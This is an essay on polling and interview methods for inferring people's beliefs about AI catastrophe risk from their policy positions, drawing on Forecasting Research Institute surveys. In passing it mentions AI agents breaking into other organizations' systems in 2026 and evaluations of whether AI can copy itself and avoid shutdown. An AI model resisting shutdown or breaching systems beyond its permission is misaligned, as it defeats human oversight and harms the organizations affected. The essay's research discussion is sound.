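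*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) has a similar result that fits both explanations. People who strongly agreed that AI spreads misinformation had a 56% chance of fearing that it will become uncontrollable. Of those who thought current regulation was not strict enough, 60% were strongly concerned about losing control, compared with 29% of those who thought it appropriate. Someone's call for stricter rules is therefore evidence that they fear uncontrollable AI. But they may fear it because they dislike AI in general, or want stricter rules because of misinformation.

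Both explanations are probably partly true. Wariness seems more likely to explain the views of people who have barely thought about AI, while shared premises seem more likely for those who can explain how one worry leads to the other. The risk statement is also a poor measure of belief because it includes a call for "regulation, or pauses". Some respondents may have agreed with it because they wanted regulation, without thinking humanity was in danger.

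### Answering to support a side

Survey answers may not reflect beliefs. In expressive answering, a person picks the answer that praises their side or criticizes the other, whatever they think is true. A Democrat who is fairly relaxed about AI might tell a pollster that it is moving too fast to criticize Trump's handling of it. Most adults disapproved of his performance on AI in the AP-NORC poll (67%).

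The political scientist John Bullock (not the Bullock who analyzed the Sentience Institute's survey) and colleagues looked for expressive answering in a 2015 paper. They asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions whose answers reflect well or badly on a party, such as whether the deficit rose under Bill Clinton. Offering some participants a small payment for each correct answer cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. At that rate, only 4 points of a 20-point difference in stated beliefs would be real disagreement, and the rest would be a mixture of answers meant to support a party and guesses by people who didn't know.

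Other studies have found much less expressive responding. Berinsky (2018) ran several experiments on political rumors, such as the false claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, and tried to make expressive answers less attractive. Hardly anyone changed their answer, which suggests that most people who endorsed the rumors believed them. Peterson and Iyengar (2021) found that sizable party gaps in factual beliefs remained when they paid people for correct answers. Payment can also distort answers, because people may give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct instead of their own opinion.

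Payment may also fail to correct biased thinking. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023) reports four studies in which people judged whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. Their ideology affected their judgments, and bonuses for getting the logic right did not reduce the effect. Since they wanted the money, their mistakes were sincere.

Expressive answering probably accounts for some of the party gap on factual questions, but the share could be small or large depending on the subject. It is especially hard to measure for AI, because the question of whether AI is moving "too fast" has no correct answer to pay for, and nobody could collect a payment for correctly predicting extinction. Researchers could instead pay for accurate forecasts of events that can be checked within a year, such as whether an AI agent will shut down a power grid.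 If Democrats and Republicans gave much closer answers when money was at stake, that would be a reason to discount the party gap in unpaid answers about AI risk.

### Compare within a party and change the sponsor

A listener who knows someone's party should compare that person's position with those of others in the party. In the CBS News poll, 41% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats wanted companies to slow down or stop. Suppose 30% of each party believes the risk from AI is high. Even if all of them wanted a slowdown, they would make up at most 44% (30/68) of the Democrats who want one and 73% (30/41) of the Republicans who do. A Republican's support can therefore be much stronger evidence of worry, because fewer Republicans support a slowdown for other reasons.

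Analysts with the full data can calculate the correlation between position and belief separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents. If worried Republicans support a slowdown much more than unworried Republicans do, party differences don't explain the link. A general feeling about AI still could, so analysts should also compare worried and unworried people who like AI equally well.

A pollster can test how much a position depends on party loyalty by changing who appears to be behind the policy. Both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, so a pollster could truthfully tell a random half of the sample that Bannon signed it and the other half that Rice did. If 60% of Republicans supported the prohibition with Bannon's name and 40% with Rice's, the position of at least a fifth of Republicans would depend on the name. A third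 group that saw no name would show whether Bannon's name raised support or Rice's lowered it.

If the name made no difference to support, people might have missed it. In *Optimizing climate change communication*, some participants apparently didn't notice who a message came from, which is common in such experiments. The pollster should therefore ask at the end who signed the statement. A change in support doesn't prove blind loyalty, because a voter may reasonably expect Bannon and Rice to want different kinds of enforcement, and so expect different drawbacks from what looks like the same policy.

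This test is harder to run on one person, who will know why you are asking if you change the sponsor halfway through a conversation. But it sometimes happens naturally, when a party leader reverses position on AI. A supporter who keeps the old position probably holds it for reasons of their own. If the supporter switches within days and can't name anything new about AI, neither position was good evidence of what they believe about the risk.

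## Ask about beliefs and policy separately

You can find out what such a supporter thinks about the risk by asking what they expect separately from what they want. "Are you worried about AI?" doesn't help much, since Vardi and Hubinger would presumably both say yes. The six questions below are more useful, and they work in an interview or a questionnaire. They use a two-year halt as the example policy.

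1. By what year is there a 50% chance that you could buy an AI system that beats nine in ten professionals at 90% or more of the tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times what the people cost? You can answer "never".
2. Suppose governments adopt no new rules on AI and companies don't agree to slow down. What is the chance that, at some point before 2100, AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years? How much of that chance comes from AI that people can't control, how much from people who misuse AI, and how much from anything else?
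3. Now suppose that the United States and China stop training more capable AI for two years, starting in 2027, and inspect each other's data centers. What is the chance then?
4. Suppose you learned that the chance without the halt was really 1%. Would you support the halt? What if it was 10%, or 50%?
5. Apart from any change in that risk, what would people lose or gain from the halt? When you weigh this up, do you count only your own country, everyone alive today, or future generations as well?
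6. What could you learn in the next few years that would change your mind about the halt?

### What each question is for

The long definition of the milestone is a simplified version of one in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In spring 2026 the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, expected this by 2050. Because the 2050 date assumes the panel will agree before 2100, someone who gave exactly those answers would see only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80%).

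The interviewer should also record the date, because timelines become outdated. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

The question about catastrophe assumes no new policy because the P(doom) people usually quote already accounts for what governments may do. For example, some panelists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

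A good question about beliefs also specifies how bad the catastrophe has to be. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by then at only 5%. Asked about "an AI disaster", the same expert could give either answer. Someone who mainly fears dictatorship needs a separate question, since a dictatorship might not kill a tenth of humanity. If progress is rapid, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

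Asking someone to estimate the risk again, assuming the policy is in place, shows how well they expect the policy to work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Taken at face value, these medians imply that the measures would remove about two-thirds of the risk. An interviewer should also ask how the policy might backfire, because the new estimate combines the risk the policy removes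 with any risk it adds.

Asking whether someone would support the halt if the risk were 1%, 10% or 50% shows roughly where their threshold is, without any algebra. Someone who would support it at 10% but not at 1% has a threshold between the two, provided they assume that the halt removes the same share of the risk each time. If they would support it at 1%, the next question is whether they would support it at zero. Someone who says yes to that has reasons that don't depend on the risk of catastrophe. The answers can also contradict each other. If someone puts the risk at 20% and says they would support the halt at 10%, but opposes it, at least one of those answers needs another look.

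The questions about costs and whose interests count help explain why the threshold is where it is. The last question shows which belief or value the position depends on.

### Ask for the position last

Someone who has just backed a halt may raise their estimate of the risk to justify it, much as some of Campbell and Kay's participants doubted a problem because they disliked the remedy. The request for a risk estimate therefore comes before any mention of policy in the list. The figures of 1%, 10% and 50% also have to come after the person's own estimate, because they would otherwise suggest an answer.

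Asking about risk first may change people's answers about policy. A voter who has just spent five minutes thinking about how AI might kill a tenth of humanity may support a halt more than they did before the survey. A pollster who mainly wants to measure support should therefore ask about it first. A pollster who wants to measure both beliefs and support can ask a random half of the sample for their position at the start and the other half at the end. If support is 60% in one half and 70% in the other, the questions about risk probably affected the answers.

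A company head has already taken a public position on policy, so an interviewer can't ask about beliefs first. The interviewer can still avoid opening with a reminder of that position.

### An invented example

Suppose Maya and Tom both tell a pollster that they support the two-year halt, and Ruth opposes it. Then they answer the six questions.

| | Maya (supports) | Tom (supports) | Ruth (opposes) |
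|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of the milestone by | 2030 | 2050 | 2030 |
| Risk without the halt | 40%, mostly from AI that people can't control | 2%, mostly from misuse | 40%, mostly from AI that people can't control |
| Risk with the halt | 25% | 1.5% | 41% |
| Support if the risk were 1%, 10%, 50% | No, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes | No, no, no |
| Costs and whose interests count | Medicines would come later; counts future generations | Workers would gain time to retrain; counts his own country | Governments would spy on research; counts future generations |
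| What would change their mind | A reliable test of what an AI system is trying to do | Evidence that people who lose jobs to AI soon find others | Evidence that inspectors can detect secret training |

Maya's estimate of the risk is 20 times Tom's, though the poll counts them as the same. Tom would support the halt even if the risk were zero, because he wants to slow job losses.

Ruth agrees with Maya about when powerful AI will arrive, how dangerous it is, and whose lives matter. But she thinks the halt would remove only a tenth of the risk, or four percentage points, and add five points by driving the work into secret military laboratories. Even if she put the risk at 50%, she would expect the halt to remove five points and add five, so she would see no gain in safety to weigh against the spying.

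Maya's answers also show roughly how bad she thinks the halt's downsides are. She expects the halt to remove 15 of the 40 percentage points of risk, or 37.5% of the total. Removing the same share of a 1% risk would lower it by about 0.4 points, which she doesn't think would justify the halt. Removing that share of a 10% risk would lower it by about 3.8 points, which she thinks would. So she considers the downsides about as bad as an added risk of somewhere between 0.4 and 3.8 percentage points.

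A campaigner could use this information. Better inspections might win Ruth's support, and a generous scheme for laid-off workers might end Tom's. Telling either of them more about the dangers of superintelligence would probably not change their position.

### Skeptics and worried experts compare forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out why real people's estimates differ so much. In April and May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to identify what they disagree about. It published *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* in 2024, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) described the study in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

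The institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the other two were experts in relevant subjects. All the concerned participants were experts. For eight weeks, both groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

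At the start, the median skeptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

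Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming doesn't explain it either. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

They disagreed much more about what would happen after that. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. A listener could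 therefore find a gap of more than a hundredfold or hardly any, depending on the question.

The skeptics' low estimates didn't necessarily make them relaxed about policy. One thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same response as a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold". Someone who knew only that this person wanted strong action might well have placed them in the other group.

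The study was small, and the concerned participants came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. It also took place long before AI agents broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, so the same people might give different figures now.

### What the institute's expert panel expects

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys of the public, superforecasters, and experts, including computer scientists and economists. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how much AI will matter by 2040. On the scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters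 of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, so broad views of AI seem fairly stable.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It did so for two scenarios. In one, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, and in the other it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

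| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people could accept all these figures and still give different estimates of the overall risk. If we ignore anything between the scenarios, someone who thinks rapid progress is 25% likely would put the risk by 2100 at 4%, and someone who thinks it is 75% likely would put it at 8%. The milestone question helps an interviewer notice this.

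The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the benefits of AI progress. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The panel also expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 with rapid progress, compared with 85 with slow progress, but expects people's satisfaction with their lives to barely change either way.

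These forecasts show why it matters whose interests a person counts. Going from slow to rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by 2100. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people, about a tenth of today's population, the added risk would amount to 64 million expected deaths. If the difference in deaths from the three diseases stayed the same from 2050 to 2100, rapid progress would save about 58 million people. The totals are close, so which pace looks better can depend on whether a person also counts future generations or expects AI to cure many other diseases.

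The median expert on the panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as such a restriction because both models had already been released.

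### Why nobody can pay for an honest P(doom)

People may give a figure they don't believe. For ordinary events, researchers can discourage this with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a score. One of the best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a person believes the probability is *b* but reports *r*, their expected score is

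*b*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *b*)*r*² = *b*(1 − *b*) + (*r* − *b*)²

The person's report doesn't affect *b*(1 − *b*), and (*r* − *b*)² is smallest when they report exactly what they believe. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely but says 90% should expect a score 0.04 worse than if they had said 70%.

The rule rewards the wrong answer for questions about extinction. If everyone dies, nobody gets a score, so the forecaster cares only about the case where humanity survives. The formula then reduces to (1 − *b*)*r*², which is smallest when *r* is zero. Even a person who thought extinction was 90% likely would do best to say 0%.

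Scoring rewards honest forecasts of rare disasters that leave survivors, but only slightly. Someone who believes the chance is 1% but reports 0% worsens their expected score by 0.0001, which is one cent if a full point is worth $100. *Are there superforecasts for existential risk* raises the same problem for forecasts of nuclear war within a year.

Refusing a bet on extinction doesn't show that someone is unworried, even if the bet would pay them in advance. If a skeptic pays a worried person $100 now in return for $200 in ten years if humanity is still here, the bet amounts to a loan at about 7% a year. A bank couldn't collect after extinction either, so a worried person who can borrow at a lower rate would do better to go to the bank.

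Researchers could also reward people for predicting other people's forecasts, since those predictions can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that tried such bonuses. But they pay people to know the consensus, so someone with an unusual view would have to set it aside to win. Anonymity may encourage honest answers here more than money does.

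A good record on short-term questions also doesn't show whose long-term estimate to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 of the tournament's questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

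### Finding a crux

People find it easy to say that "better evidence" would change their mind. It is more useful to ask them how likely a particular finding is, and what they would think the risk was with and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some finding. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% with the finding and rise to 29.7% without it. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. If someone says that good news would halve their estimate and bad news would not change it, their answers are inconsistent, and their starting estimate was probably too high.

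In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Such a small change is unsurprising, because if a single question could settle so large a disagreement, the two sides would probably be closer already.

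The groups also had mostly different cruxes. The concerned participants would have learned most from progress in making AI pursue its makers' goals, and the skeptics from lethal new technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power. So it is better to let people name their own crux than to make them choose from a list. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* supports this, since questions drawn from interviews with 24 experts and forecasters were more informative than standard ones.

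The crux of someone's view on AI risk may not be the crux of their view on policy. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast and found, as the institute had, that people disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, and less about morals. But that analysis covers disagreements about risk, not policy. Tom supports the halt because of what happens to workers, so no discovery about superintelligence would change his position.

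People don't always know how they will react, either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before and after a trial that tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work relevant to making viruses. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 30 left their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some may have had good reason not to change their estimates, since the trial tested only part of what an attacker would need. Still, it is worth writing down what a person says would change their mind and asking them again when it happens.

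### The ideological Turing test

A listener can get answers to all six questions and still misunderstand the person. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested the ideological Turing test as a way to check understanding. Multicore explains in *Ideological Turing Tests* that you pretend to hold an opposing view, and you pass if observers can't reliably tell you from someone who holds it. Caplan offered to join a chat room with five liberal social scientists, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal.

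A reporter who wrote that Ruth opposes the halt because she thinks AI is safe would fail this test. To pass, the reporter would have to explain her fear of secret military laboratories. A quicker test is to guess the person's numbers before hearing them. A listener who guesses 3% for Ruth and then hears 40% learns how far off they were in inferring her beliefs from her position.

Passing an Ideological Turing Test may be easier than it sounds. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Democrats and Republicans wrote statements as themselves and as each other, and 746 readers could earn up to $4 for telling which were real. Both sides could pass. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) reports a similar test on three divisive topics in Britain. According to Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, 54% to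 71% of the impostors passed, and those who did were less inclined to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

A short statement can pass an Ideological Turing Test using only familiar slogans. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* therefore proposes a harder version, in which expert judges question the impostor at length and the impostor can't leave out inconvenient evidence.

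An interviewer could also ask the respondent to argue the other side, but should save this until the end of the interview. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) found in an experiment with 203 people that arguing the opposite side shifted participants' own stance.

### When the answers aren't firm beliefs

People's estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament, the median college graduate put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2%. The institute later gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The examples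 may have lowered the second set of answers, and asking for a percentage may have raised the first, so neither figure is a good guide to what those people believed.

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's staff write that people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until asked about it, and then overestimate its probability. Asking about the risk can therefore create some of the worry that the interviewer is trying to measure.

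Comparisons may be steadier than numerical estimates. A person who can't choose between 0.1% and 3% may be quite sure that AI is more dangerous than an asteroid and less dangerous than nuclear war. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) suggests that small random disturbances often don't affect such judgments, but also notes that people's comparisons routinely break basic rules of probability.

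A very low figure may also leave out the person's doubts about their own reasoning. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) identifies this problem in scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose Erik has an argument that puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but he thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. His overall estimate should then be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. If he says "one in a million", it helps to ask how sure he is of the argument.

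Some people's beliefs are too vague to express as a single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) compares them to beliefs about a die when you have seen only three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, and at most four do. If you had to name a probability of rolling a star, you might say one in three, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star, but that number wouldn't show how little you know about the die.

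Lohn proposes splitting a person's confidence into three parts: how sure they are of a catastrophe, how sure they are that there won't be one, and how much they don't know. Someone who says 25% might be 25% sure of a catastrophe and 75% sure of none. Or they might be 0.1% sure of one, 0.3% sure of none, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. The ratio is one to three in both cases, so both people say 25%. But a single alarming incident might move the second person to 60%, while the first would probably need much more. Lohn recommends asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one. An interviewer should also accept a range or "I don't know", and shouldn't record the latter as 50%.

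The reasons people give can be less reliable than their numbers. Many people don't know why they hold a view, so they come up with a plausible reason when asked. Tom might say he supports the halt because of bioweapons, which sound more serious than office jobs. His other answers would contradict this, since he would support the halt even if the risk of catastrophe were zero. In a large survey, a pollster can test a reason by telling a random half of the sample to assume the problem has gone away. If support for the halt is the same in both halves, most people's support probably didn't depend on that problem.

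### When the position is better evidence

A senator's stated view of a testing law is a good predictor of how they will vote on it, and knowing their P(doom) will add little. A policy position can also be better evidence of what someone believes than the probability they give, especially if they have never thought in probabilities. For example, if a voter has backed every proposed limit on AI for three years, that record shows more about their beliefs than a 15% estimate they came up with during a phone survey.

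The same is true of people with a reason to slant their answers. Nobody can check whether a company head's stated P(doom) is sincere, but their support for a law is more credible if the law would cost the company a lot of money.

A narrow position, such as wanting tests for bioweapons and no other rules, can also reveal a threat model without a single number.
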